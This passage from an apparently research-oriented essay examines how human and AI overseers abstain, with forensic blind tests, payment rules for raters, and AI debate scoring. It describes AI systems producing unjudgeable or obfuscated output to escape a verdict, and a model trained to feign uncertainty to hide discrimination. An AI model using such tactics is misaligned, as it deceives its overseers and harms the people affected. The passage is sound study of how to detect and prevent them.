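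The choice of pairs also affects $r$. Adding many obvious pairs and many hopeless ones increases the variance between pairs and lowers $r$, even if the examiners stay the same. Luby and Kadane acknowledge that the fingerprint study may have a low ratio partly because its prints were more varied. They also warn that extreme cases can produce odd results. One example is the group of examiners who never made eliminations. For bullets from different guns, the raw variances give this group a failure rate of 26%, while the model gives 99.5%.

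In *‘Inconclusives’*, a 2026 commentary on the method, Biedermann welcomes the attention to patterns but suspects that the failure rate implicitly treats some inconclusives as errors. If a single inconclusive can't be an error, it is unclear how a share of them can become potential errors when added up. Biedermann also insists that "inconclusive" describes an examiner's report, never the pair itself, which can only be easier or harder to decide. These objections apply mainly to the failure rate. The share $r$ is still useful for deciding whether to investigate the overseers or the cases.

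### Answers that never arrived

Examiners in these studies also leave many items blank. Khan and Carriquiry examined a palm-print study in which 328 people enrolled and 226 took part. Only 185 gave a decision, including "inconclusive", on at least one pair of prints from different people. Those 185 were assigned 4,070 such pairs and gave decisions on 2,560. They left some of the rest blank and judged the print unfit for comparison in others.

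Khan and Carriquiry looked for signs that examiners who left items blank were also more likely to make mistakes. Examiners who worked outside the United States made half of the study's false positives but were only 18% of the participants. They were 29% of those who left more than half of their items blank, compared with 19% of everyone in the analysis (p = 0.049). Examiners from unaccredited laboratories showed a similar pattern (p = 0.031), but two other groups with higher error rates did not. This is weak evidence because there were four tests and the two positive results were close to the usual cut-off. Khan and Carriquiry also describe the first result as weak evidence.

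They also simulated how much error such gaps could hide. They gave 173 imaginary examiners 20 comparisons each, made ten examiners much more error-prone than the others, and removed about 18% of the answers. When examiners skipped 87% of the items they would have got wrong, the false positive rate among the remaining answers was 0.7%, the same as in the FBI study. The rate with every answer included was 3.6%.

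The simulation shows that the actual error rate can be five times as high as a low observed rate, but it doesn't show that this happened in the FBI study. Data released later fit the simulation poorly. All the false positives in the data came from examiners who had answered every item, whereas the simulated examiners with false positives had also skipped items. Khan and Carriquiry report this mismatch and say their simple model does not represent the real pattern. The released data still left out the assigned items that nobody had answered, so outsiders couldn't work out whether the missing answers had made the observed error rate too low.

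Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, analyze the palm-print data with models that estimate each missing answer together with the error rate. They find that error rates reported as low as 0.4% could be at least 8.4% when inconclusives count as correct, and over 28% when inconclusives count as missing answers. These estimates rest on assumptions that the available data can't fully test, and Khan and Carriquiry say that their models are not the solution to the problem. In 61% of the cases in which an examiner answered "inconclusive", another examiner reached a decision on the same pair, which is a direct sign that not all the inconclusives were unavoidable.

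### Applying the method to raters and AI judges

Suppose five raters make the same 100 comparisons between AI outputs and abstain on 5, 10, 10, 15 and 60 of them. Suppose also that whenever one rater abstains, every rater with at least as many abstentions does too. The average abstention rate is 20%. The variance is 0.041 between raters and 0.068 between comparisons, so $r$, the raters' share of the sum, is 38%. Without the fifth rater, the average falls to 10% and $r$ to 2%. Most of the other four raters' abstentions are on the same few hard comparisons, which the developer could send to a specialist or rewrite.

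The calculation doesn't show whether the fifth rater is too cautious or the other four are too bold, but seeded items can help settle this. If the four are right on nearly all the seeded items the fifth abstained on, the fifth probably needs training. If they are right only half the time, the fifth was correct to abstain and the other four have been guessing.

With AI judges, each combination of model and prompt should count as a separate overseer. Xu's four judges took a side on the same claims far more often under the shorter prompt. A developer who runs one model with one prompt cannot measure variance between overseers, and may blame the cases for abstentions that a different prompt would prevent. One practical advantage of AI judges is that a developer can have every judge rate every case, as in MedQADE, and so avoid the uneven assignments that complicated the bullet study.

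The developer needs a record of each overseer's response to each case, because totals for each overseer can't show whether several overseers abstained on the same case. Luby and Kadane found that most forensic studies do not publish such records. Khan and Carriquiry add that the record must include every case that an overseer received but never answered, and must link responses to facts about the overseer. Several overseers also need to judge each case. If each comparison goes to only one rater, nobody can tell a cautious rater from one who was given hard comparisons.

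## Abstaining to avoid being found wrong

Suppose a rater has checked an answer about income tax and is 90% sure that it is wrong. The instructions ask raters to give a verdict if they are at least 75% sure. But the rater has heard that the company dismisses people after three mistakes on the items it audits, so they click "cannot judge". This is strategic abstention, in which a rater could give a useful verdict but withholds it because of the consequences for themselves. A rater who was only 60% sure would have abstained out of honest doubt, while a satisficing rater would have abstained without checking the answer.

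Honest doubt, satisficing and strategic abstention all leave the same entry in the record, but they should respond to different changes. Better evidence should reduce honest doubt, shorter tasks should reduce satisficing, and strategic abstention should fall when raters believe that nobody will check their verdicts. One way to look for strategic abstention is therefore to compare people who know that a case is a test with people who don't. Most researchers can't do this easily. Monson and colleagues had to tell the firearms examiners in the FBI study that they were taking part, because the law requires it for research on people. A laboratory has more freedom to test its own staff without telling them.

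### Mock cases in Houston

In December 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center began mixing mock cases into its firearms examiners' ordinary work. According to *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022), staff from a separate quality division fire guns that the police are about to destroy, that belong to colleagues, or that come from the laboratory's reference collection. They mark the bullets with an ultraviolet pen so they can later tell which gun fired each one, then package everything like a police submission. The target is about 5% of the usual caseload, or one mock case a month. Examiners know that some cases are mock but not which ones. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, the laboratory runs blind tests in six forensic disciplines and can use them to measure performance at different levels of difficulty.

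By June 2021, 11 examiners had completed 51 mock firearms cases. They made no wrong identifications or eliminations, but they answered "inconclusive" on 40% of the comparisons. The laboratory had deliberately chosen difficult evidence, including bullets from Glock pistols, which mark bullets poorly, so the 40% rate is weak evidence of how often examiners abstain in real cases.

Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* reports that three of the 11 examiners recognised mock cases, one of them because a gun smelled too old for the case it supposedly came from. The laboratory encouraged examiners to report their suspicions. They received a gift card for a correct guess and owed the director a dollar if they mistook a real case for a test.

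In 2025 the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, with the laboratory's director Peter Stout and others, compared the tests that examiners had recognised as tests with those they hadn't. Examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had recognised the test. If this is a relative increase, 40 inconclusive answers in every 100 comparisons would become about 57. Scurich considers the result direct proof that examiners behave differently when they know they are being tested.

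The result fits strategic abstention, but recognising a test was not randomly assigned. Examiners who are good at spotting tests may also be more cautious, and with only three of them, one person's habits could explain much of the difference. Whatever made a mock case look odd could also have made it harder or easier to judge. An examiner who knows that no real defendant is involved might also put in less effort and abstain for that reason, which would be satisficing rather than fear of being found wrong.

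Other specialists objected too. Stout told Undark that the programme was set up for quality control and that its few examiners may not represent the roughly 900 in the country. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said the paper quoted his testimony without important context, and that comparing one laboratory with national studies was "comparing apples to oranges". Max Guyll, who led the cartridge-case study, said several problems prevent firm conclusions. Scurich replied that the criticisms were not substantial. By March 2026 the journal that published the paper had opened an investigation into the concerns, according to its editor-in-chief. The 43.5% figure is best treated as provisional.

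Scurich and colleagues also point to a wider gap between ordinary casework, where examiners in a 2022 survey put their inconclusive rate at about 20%, and declared studies, where the rate has exceeded 50%. But the Houston examiners called 40% of comparisons inconclusive even though they mostly believed that the cases were real. Difficult evidence can therefore produce much of such a gap without any fear of being tested, although the Houston rate is also higher because it counts comparisons rather than cases.

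Examiners might also abstain to favour one side. In Iowa State University's *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method*, the psychologist Gary Wells accuses firearms experts of failing to report evidence that helps the defence, because they report mismatches as inconclusive more often than matches. The Houston examiners showed the same imbalance, with 74% inconclusive when the guns differed and 31% when the gun was the same. The imbalance alone doesn't show a motive, since it could have more innocent explanations, such as the laboratory rules against eliminations mentioned earlier. Houston has no such rule, but Neuman and colleagues explain that an elimination needs more evidence, because damage or different ammunition can make one gun leave different marks.

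### A test on which abstaining was safe

Tests can also push people towards giving a verdict. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines a 2023 proficiency test in which examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun. None came from that gun. One came from a different type of gun, and almost everyone ruled out a match. For each of the other three, about 48% of examiners answered "inconclusive", about a third correctly ruled out a match, and about 19% wrongly declared a match.

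The company that ran the test accepted both "elimination" and "inconclusive" as correct for these three bullets, the second because it was the most common answer. Examiners could therefore lose marks on them by giving a verdict but not by abstaining. Scurich and Albright add that examiners boast of flawless records on such tests and that courts hear the results as evidence of their skill. One wrong identification would end a flawless record, but inconclusives accepted as correct would not affect it.

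Yet more than half of the answers were verdicts. The examiners' professional association asked some of those who had made false identifications what had happened. Some had assumed that at least one bullet must match. Another said they had planned to answer "inconclusive" but believed their laboratory no longer allowed it, so they gave the verdict they were closest to. Discouraging abstention can therefore cause the errors that strategic abstainers are trying to avoid.

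Many of the abstentions may also have been honest. The bullets varied from one test kit to the next, even though they came from the same guns. One laboratory bought two kits and found that the marks on the bullets were good enough for a verdict in the first kit but not in the second.

### Paying for candour

Employers can make abstention more or less attractive through pay. If raters earn the same for every item and lose their jobs over mistakes, abstaining is always the safest choice. If they earn a bonus for right verdicts and lose nothing for wrong ones, they should always guess. Suppose instead that, on seeded items, a right verdict earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong verdict loses $k$ points. A rater whose chance of being right is $p$ gains by answering when

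$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With $k=3$, answering has a higher expected payment than abstaining only above 75% confidence, and with $k=9$ only above 90%. This payment rule implements Chow's rule with $c = 1/(1+k)$.

Raters can't tell which items are seeded, so the rule influences all their verdicts, but the stakes per item are small. A rater who is 85% sure expects to gain 0.4 points by answering a seeded item when $k=3$. If 5% of items are seeded and a point is worth 10 cents, the expected gain is 0.02 points per item, or a fifth of a cent, which is unlikely to outweigh even a slight fear of trouble.

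Crowdsourcing platforms usually don't let employers fine workers. An employer could instead pay the full amount for a right answer, 75% of it for a skip and nothing for a wrong answer. The threshold would still be 75%, but a worker who skipped everything would earn 75% of the maximum. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, propose multiplying the rewards instead of adding them. The bonus starts at a fixed sum. For each seeded item, a right answer divides the bonus by the chosen threshold $T$, a skip leaves it unchanged and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. With a threshold of 50%, three seeded items and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer.

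This rewards candour. Suppose a worker's bonus is currently $B$. Skipping the next item keeps it at $B$. Answering changes it to $B/T$ with probability $p$ and to zero otherwise, so the expected bonus is $pB/T$, which is more than $B$ exactly when $p$ is above $T$.

Wiping out the whole bonus for one mistake looks harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that no gentler rule would work under one mild condition. They call it the "no-free-lunch" axiom: a worker who attempts some seeded items and gets all of them wrong should receive the minimum payment. Take the minimum to be zero. A worker whose confidence is exactly $T$ must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so for any item, with the responses to the others held fixed,

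$$T f(\text{right}) + (1-T) f(\text{wrong}) = f(\text{skip}),$$

where $f$ is the payment. Now imagine a worker who gets one item wrong and skips the rest. By the axiom, this worker is paid nothing. If the worker had answered one of the skipped items, the right-hand side of the equation would be zero. Payments can't be negative, so both payments on the left must be zero too. Repeating this step for the other items shows that one mistake always wipes out the bonus. With $f(\text{wrong})$ equal to zero, the equation gives $f(\text{right}) = f(\text{skip})/T$, which is the multiplication rule. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) derives the same result from a general theory of truthful scoring.

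The table compares the expected bonuses under the two rules for questions with two possible answers, with a threshold of 75% and a maximum bonus of 80 cents.

| Worker | Adding rewards | Multiplying, 3 seeded items | Multiplying, 10 seeded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every answer | 80 cents | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| Is 90% sure of every answer | 72 cents | 58 cents | 28 cents |
| Skips everything | 60 cents | 34 cents | 4.5 cents |
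| Guesses everything | 40 cents | 10 cents | Less than 0.1 cents |

Multiplying makes skipping everything much less profitable, especially with many seeded items. But it also makes good workers' pay unpredictable. With ten seeded items, the worker who is 90% sure of every answer has only a 35% chance of earning the 80 cents and otherwise gets no bonus.

### What the experiments showed

Shah and Zhou tested the rule in nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The tasks ranged from labelling images to transcribing speech. In each one, 35 workers were paid a fixed amount per correct answer and could not skip, 35 could skip under the multiplying rule, and 35 could also state how confident they were. Workers completed 945 tasks in total.

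Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they attempted, at a similar or lower total cost. Because they may just have skipped the hard questions, the researchers also combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks and scored the result on every question. Letting workers skip lowered this error rate in most cases, often by half or more.

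The experiments changed the payment rule and the skip option together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement. A skip button with ordinary pay might have done nearly as well. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and don't expect moderate changes in the payment amounts to affect the results much, because workers had only brief experience with the rule and little money was at stake. They expect the incentives to matter more once workers have had time to look for ways to exploit a payment scheme.

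### Where payment rules fail

A payment rule needs known answers. For a question such as which of two poems is better, an employer might use the majority's choice as the answer, but raters would then earn most by predicting the majority and abstaining whenever they expected to disagree with it. Scoring by consensus can also make abstaining a correct answer, as happened in the bullet test once "inconclusive" was the most common response. The examiners' association also worried that such scoring could penalise a skilled examiner who noticed a subtle clue that most others missed.

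Payment rules also fail when raters fear something worse than a lost bonus. Suppose the rule sets $k=3$, so the employer expects raters to answer whenever they are more than 75% confident. If a wrong verdict also raises the risk of dismissal, and a rater values that extra risk at 6 points, then a mistake is as bad for the rater as losing 9 points. The rater therefore answers only above 90% confidence, and the employer loses the verdicts held with 75% to 90% confidence. Raising the bonus would help, but it may be cheaper to promise that a single mistake will never lead to dismissal, or to judge raters on their abstentions on seeded items as well as their errors.

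Even a rater with a secure job may dislike risk. Under the multiplying rule, a worker who values money by its square root (so that four times the bonus is worth only twice as much to them) answers when $p$ is above $\sqrt{T}$, which raises a 75% threshold to about 87%. Shah and Zhou adapt their rule to such preferences, but an employer has to know the preferences to use that version. They argue that risk matters little in practice, because a worker who does many short tasks a day will earn close to the average. This argument is convincing when a worker risks an 80-cent bonus, but not when they could lose their job.

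For AI judges, a developer could use the same points as a training reward instead of money. The points would have to be based on cases with reliable answers, which raises the first problem again.

### What the judged system gains from an abstention

Abstention also affects the system whose work the overseer is judging. Suppose that, during training, an AI system earns 1 when its output passes, −1 when it fails and $r$ when the overseer abstains. If the best output the overseer can judge would pass with probability $q$, its expected reward is

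$$q - (1-q) = 2q-1.$$

The system therefore gains by producing output the overseer can't judge whenever $r$ is greater than $2q-1$. If an abstention earns 0, this is true of every task where the system would pass less than half the time. If an abstention earns 0.5, the threshold rises from half to 75%. This can happen without the system planning it, because training strengthens whatever earns more reward, and that could include long, obscure answers to hard questions. A losing debater has the same incentive if a draw scores better than a defeat.

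Setting $r$ to −1 removes the temptation but, as noted earlier, discourages correct work that the overseer can't verify. Suppose a system can solve a maths problem in two ways. An advanced method is right 90% of the time, but the judge can follow it only half the time and otherwise abstains. An elementary method is right 60% of the time and the judge can always follow it. The expected rewards are

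$$\tfrac12(0.8) + \tfrac12 r = 0.4 + 0.5r \quad\text{for the advanced method, and}\quad 0.2 \quad\text{for the elementary one.}$$

Training favours the better method only if $r$ is above −0.4. On a harder problem where the system's best readable answer passes 25% of the time, that answer's expected reward is −0.5. To stop the system from writing an unreadable answer instead, $r$ must be below −0.5, so no single value of $r$ works for both problems.

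Escalating some of the abstained cases can solve this, if a stronger overseer exists. Suppose that a specialist correctly settles a random 20% of them, and the rest earn −0.5. Unreadable nonsense then earns

$$0.2(-1) + 0.8(-0.5) = -0.6,$$

which is worse than the −0.5 from an honest attempt at the hard problem. An advanced solution that the judge can't follow earns $0.2(0.8)+0.8(-0.5) = -0.24$ on average. The advanced method as a whole earns 0.28, which beats the elementary method's 0.2. The spot checks work because the specialist can tell correct work from nonsense, whereas a fixed $r$ treats them alike.

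### Uncertainty as a pretext

An institution that runs an automated judge may also want it to abstain. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. Its model reports that it is "uncertain" about them, and the lender sends them into a long and demanding review that many will abandon, so regulators see few rejections. An AI developer could have a similar motive, since a judge that abstains on one kind of harmful reply will make a model look safer if the developer leaves those cases out of the results.

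The researchers built such a model to show that this is possible. They trained it normally on most people. For the targeted group, they trained it to give the correct answer a probability of only

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C},$$

where $C$ is the number of possible answers and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that keeps the correct answer ahead. With two answers and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the model learns to be 60% sure. A lender that requires 75% confidence would then refuse to decide on nearly everyone in the group, while privately still knowing the model's best guess.

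In one test, the model predicted whether people would repay a loan. The manipulation targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted to borrow for home improvements, about 2% of the data. It left the model's accuracy at about 94% for this group and about 92% overall, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would not have noticed it.

An auditor can detect the manipulation by checking calibration, because a model that is right 94% of the time shouldn't report 60% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues propose that the auditor supply cases with known answers, group the model's predictions by confidence, and compare the confidence in each group with the share of right answers. In the loan test, the manipulation raised the average gap from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, and the gap reached 11 points in the confidence range it targeted. That is well below the 34 points between 60%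 and 94%, probably because the range also included applicants for whom the model's uncertainty was genuine. Auditors who suspect discrimination against a particular group of people should therefore also check calibration for that group separately.

Institutions may refuse to hand over their models, and an auditor who asked only for confidence scores could receive invented ones. The proposed audit therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, so the auditor learns only whether the model passed. The institution first commits to a particular model, then proves that this model produced the scores and that no confidence range has a gap above the auditor's limit.

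The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, so 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. For a model that estimated age from photographs, the researchers put the time at 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000. The language models that serve as AI judges are far larger than either, so auditing them this way would be impractical without faster proofs.

The audit can also miss a manipulation if the auditor's cases include too few people from the targeted group. A higher $\varepsilon$ makes the manipulation harder to spot, but also less effective. A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, since models can be badly calibrated by accident, but Rabanser and colleagues say it should lead to further investigation. Passing the audit doesn't show that an institution treats people fairly, either. The institution could collect less information about the people it wants to avoid,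 so that the model is genuinely uncertain about them, or make the review unnecessarily slow.

### Abstaining for the sake of the result

Some people who could give a better-than-chance verdict have a good reason not to. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) studies elections in which voters want the better candidate to win but some know more than others. A vote changes the result only when the other votes are almost evenly split, and then an uninformed vote may cancel an informed one. An uninformed voter can therefore do better by abstaining, even if voting is free and the voter leans slightly towards one candidate.

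The same can happen on a panel of raters. Suppose one rater is right 95% of the time about contract law and the other two are right 55% of the time, with independent errors. If all three vote, the majority is right in only 77% of cases:

$$0.95\,(1-0.45^2) + 0.05\,(0.55^2) \approx 0.77.$$

If the two weaker raters abstain, the panel is right 95% of the time. Abstaining improves the result, even though it might look like an attempt to avoid mistakes. An employer who penalised it would make the panel less accurate.

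This argument depends on someone better informed giving a verdict. If all three raters are right 55% of the time, the majority is right 57% of the time, so an abstention loses useful information. A developer who knows each rater's accuracy can also make abstention unnecessary by giving the expert's vote enough weight that the other two can't overturn it. But raters may know better than the developer which cases are outside their expertise. The argument doesn't apply when each item goes to a single rater, as in much preference data, because no expert can be outvoted.

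### Finding strategic abstention

Developers can use seeded items to see whether raters abstain on cases that they should be able to decide. They could follow the Houston laboratory, which tried to make its mock cases look ordinary and wanted to know when examiners recognised them. Neuman and colleagues report that the laboratory's staff did not consistently record which items they expected to be inconclusive, which made the results harder to interpret. Developers should therefore decide beforehand which seeded items contain enough evidence for a verdict. They should include some that do not, because raters who learn that every checked item has an answer may stop abstaining altogether, like the examiners who assumed that one bullet had to match.

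Developers can also run deliberately the experiment that happened by accident in Houston. They could choose half of the items at random, tell raters that those items will count towards their record, and compare the abstention rates for the two halves. Since chance decides which items count, the difference can't come from odd-looking cases or unusually cautious raters. A crime laboratory with one mock case a month would need years to collect enough data, but a rating company wouldn't. If raters normally abstain on 10% of items, detecting a 43.5% relative increase would take roughly 900 items in each half. Raters may still put different amounts of effort into the two halves, so developers should also compare the time spent on each.

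A third check is to use the forced follow-up described earlier on a random sample of abstentions with known answers. Raters who follow a 75% threshold and know how sure they are should be right on at most about 75% of these. A rater with 75% accuracy would get 43 or more of 50 forced verdicts right less than 5% of the time, so a rater who does this well is probably withholding verdicts they could have given.

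The follow-up shouldn't penalize mistakes, or a frightened rater will have as much reason to fear it as the original question. It can still reward right answers. With $k=3$ and a follow-up on one abstention in ten, a reward of 1 point for a right answer raises the threshold for answering the original question from 75% to only 77%. A high score on the follow-up could reflect either fear or satisficing, because a lazy rater may do the work once abstaining is no longer allowed. Timing may help distinguish the two. A rater who abstained after a few seconds and then spent five minutes on the forced verdict was probably saving effort. If the rater spent five minutes before abstaining and then answered the follow-up at once, they probably already knew the answer when they abstained.

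Finally, developers can give several overseers the same items and use the variance method described earlier to look for those who abstain where the others are right. This is easier with AI outputs than with bullets because every rater sees an exact copy. Scurich and Albright describe an experiment in which researchers made nearly exact plastic copies of cartridge cases so that every examiner could judge the same marks. The answers still varied considerably, and the variation must have come from the examiners.

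The overseers should answer separately before they discuss a case. In one Houston mock case, the first examiner called two bullets inconclusive and the second identified them as coming from the same gun. After discussing the case, they agreed on "inconclusive", although the second examiner had been right. The caution was defensible because the bullets were badly distorted. But a record of only the agreed answer would have hidden the disagreement. Scurich and Albright cite a European study of real casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times as high when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion.

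Comparing overseers can't reveal caution that they all share, as with the firearms examiners. If a company dismisses raters so readily that they all abstain on the same risky items, only forced verdicts would show that they knew the answers.

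## Debate judges who cannot decide

When a debate judge abstains, the developer has to score two competing AI systems without a verdict, whereas a rater's abstention leaves only one to score. The rule for scoring abstentions affects how both debaters argue, because a debater that expects to lose may do better by leaving the judge undecided.

### Debate as a game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue against each other. Two debaters, which can be copies of the same model, each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

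Suppose two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to check one fact about passports instead of comparing everything that matters about the two destinations. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim and leave for experiments to test.

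A small experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued for different digits by revealing six pixels to a classifier that couldn't see the rest of the image. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, while the classifier recognised 59.4% from random pixels. The classifier chose whichever of the two digits it scored higher, so it always named a winner.

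Human judges will sometimes be unable to decide. Irving and colleagues want them to reward a debater that admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. Debate would be useless, though, if the best strategy were always to argue that nothing can be known. One debater might claim that a board game will last too long to settle in 100 moves. The two then play it out, and the opponent refutes the claim by winning within 100 moves. Since such a claim can be wrong, a judge can accept or reject it, and accepting it is a verdict. The judge abstains only if it can't tell whether even this claim is right.

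### What a draw is worth

Suppose that a win scores +1, a defeat −1 and a draw 0. Like the system that earned 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, a debater with a chance $p$ of winning a clear dispute expects to score $2p-1$. This is negative for the debater with the weaker case, so a draw would be an improvement. With a 20% chance of winning, it expects −0.6. It could instead bury the dispute in technical detail. If that leaves the judge undecided 70% of the time and loses the debate otherwise, the expected score rises to −0.3. In general, if confusing the judge works with probability $m$ and fails with a certain defeat, it pays when

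$$-(1-m) > 2p-1, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad m > 2p.$$

At $p=20\%$, the tactic needs to work only a little more than 40% of the time. The debater with the stronger case loses as much as its opponent gains.

Penalising both debaters 0.5 when the judge is undecided doesn't solve this. The weaker debater still prefers a certain stalemate (−0.5) to a clear dispute (−0.6), and the stronger one drops from +0.6 to −0.5. The game also stops being zero-sum, and Irving and colleagues warn that debaters with a shared interest could collude by telling lies that agree. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* nevertheless argues for scoring that isn't zero-sum, so that an honest concession scores better than a dishonest argument. Such scoring would discourage debaters from confusing the judge only if conceding also scored better than leaving the judge undecided.

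A developer could also leave undecided debates out of training, which is different from scoring them 0. Many training methods compare each result with the debater's average. If the weaker debater averages −0.6, a score of 0 counts as a success and reinforces whatever confused the judge. If the developer drops undecided debates, the weaker debater's attempts to confuse the judge affect its training only when they fail and it loses. But then neither debater gets practice on the questions that judges find hardest.

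### Four rules for an undecided judge

Suppose one debater proposes an answer and the other challenges it. In a clear dispute, the debater with the weaker case wins 20% of the time and has an average score of −0.6. The table shows that debater's average score if it leaves the judge undecided.

| Rule | Proposer with a wrong answer | Challenger of a right answer | Whom the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
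| Forced winner, chosen by a guess | 0 | 0 | The weaker case |
| Draw | 0 | 0 | The weaker case |
| Default against the proposer | −1 | +1 | The challenger, even when it is wrong |
| Reported probability of 50% | 0 | 0 | The weaker case, but not a gambler |

If undecided judges must pick a winner and guess at random, a debater who confuses them averages 0 (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), the same as for a draw. But the record shows a win, so the developer can't see how often judges were guessing. Real guesses may also favour the more fluent debater. If that debater wins 60% of them, it averages +0.2 from undecided judges. Forcing a winner works better when judges know more than they think. If judges who feel undecided still pick the stronger case 65% of the time, the weaker debater averages −0.3 instead of the 0 it would get from a draw.

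If the proposer loses whenever the judge cannot decide, the proposer bears the burden of proof. A proposer with a wrong answer then gains nothing by confusing the judge, but a challenger of a right answer gains much more than under a draw, because confusing the judge now raises its payoff from −0.6 to +1. The rule makes sense when wrongly accepting an answer is much worse than wrongly rejecting it, as when an AI system proposes a change to a power station's controls. It is hard to justify when the debaters defend rival answers of equal risk, because the choice of which debater bears the burden is then arbitrary.

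Under the last rule, the judge reports a probability $q$ that a debater is right, and that debater scores $2q-1$. This still rewards a weak debater for moving the judge from 20% to 50%, but it discourages reckless gambles. For example, a debater at 20% might consider a misleading claim that has a 30% chance of raising the judge's estimate to 60% and otherwise lowers it to zero. If the judge names whichever side is more probable, the debater is certain to lose without the claim, so making it raises the expected score from −1 to −0.4. If the score depends on the judge's probability, the claim lowers the expected score from −0.6 to −0.64. Irving and colleagues suggest graded scores for this reason, but note that they require more information from the judge.

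The judge also needs a reason to report its real doubt. A proper scoring rule provides one by giving the best expected score to whoever reports what they believe. Like the payment rules for raters, it requires questions with known answers. Debaters who state probabilities can be scored the same way. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. A dishonest debater says 99.99%, an honest one says 98%, and a judge who rewards whichever turned out closer will prefer the dishonest one 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores about 0.03 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and 7.6 points less when it is false, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

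### Scotland's third verdict

Criminal courts use a default of this kind. The prosecution has to prove guilt, and a jury that remains in doubt should acquit. For centuries, Scottish juries could acquit with a verdict of either "not guilty" or "not proven". Both had the same legal effect, and the law never defined the difference between them.

Researchers have tested the effect of the third verdict by showing filmed trials to mock juries. Some juries could choose "guilty", "not guilty" or "not proven", and others only "guilty" or "not guilty". Jurors were more likely to favour a conviction when they had only two choices. They also disagreed about what "not proven" meant, and some wrongly believed that it allowed a retrial.

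Offering jurors a second name for acquittal might lead fewer of them to convict, even though it doesn't change what happens to the accused. Some may accept an acquittal more easily when it doesn't seem to declare the accused innocent. Similarly, an "undecided" button may attract debate judges who would otherwise have accepted the proposer's answer, even if the developer treats "undecided" exactly like "the proposer is wrong".

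The Scottish Parliament voted to abolish the "not proven" verdict in September 2025. The same law raised the majority needed for a conviction from eight of 15 jurors to ten, so future conviction rates won't show the effect of abolition alone.

AI debate differs from a criminal trial in several ways. Courts favour the accused because punishing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, but many questions put to AI debaters have no side that deserves such protection. AI debaters may also choose which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one, whereas a prosecutor and a defence lawyer have fixed sides. The largest difference is that AI debaters can train on far more debates than a lawyer has cases, which lets them adapt to small differences in payoff that no jury study would reveal.

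### Arguments too long to check

A debater can confuse a judge with an argument whose flaw even an expert opponent can't find. Barnes and Christiano found this in 2020 when they tested debate with people arguing about physics problems. The dishonest debater would split their case into many plausible steps. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither could say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

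In formal logic, a debater can defend a false claim $F$ by picking a statement $A$ that has a 50% chance of being true and asserting both $A$ and "if $A$ then $F$". Exactly one of these assertions is wrong (the first if $A$ is false, the second if $A$ is true), and nobody knows which. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way with a new uncertain statement. After $k$ rounds it has made $2^k$ assertions, of which exactly one is false. With ten rounds there are 1,024, so a judge who checks one at random finds the error about 0.1% of the time.

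A more concrete example is the 617-digit number RSA-2048, which fast tests show is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factor below some number $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could identify the false claim for every $X$ could work out the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would succeed, because the honest debater could explain why finding factors is hard. They worried more about the physics arguments because those looked like honest arguments.

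Honest arguments can be long and depend on every step. In two honest physics arguments that were mapped out, less than half of the full structure contained about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument must contain an error somewhere. The judge then hears the same exchange whether or not there is an error, with one debater saying that an error is unlikely and the other saying that there probably is one.

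A judge who abstains whenever the opponent of a long argument alleges an error but can't find it avoids confidently endorsing a false conclusion, which matters a great deal if someone will act on the verdict. For training, the developer can score the abstention as a draw or as a loss for the proposer, but neither rule separates honest arguments from dishonest ones. If it counts as a draw, a dishonest proposer who obfuscates gets 0 instead of an almost certain −1, so training will favour obfuscation. If it counts as a loss, obfuscation no longer helps, but honest arguments of the same length fail too, and opponents learn that they can defeat any long argument by alleging an error they can't find.

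Checking random steps helps only with some arguments. To have a 95% chance of finding a single error among 1,024 steps, a judge would have to check 973 of them. If the conclusion could be false only when at least a tenth of the steps were wrong, 29 random checks would be enough. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust arguments that are small or robust in this sense, but they believe no such argument supports many important decisions.

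### An opponent that only has to doubt

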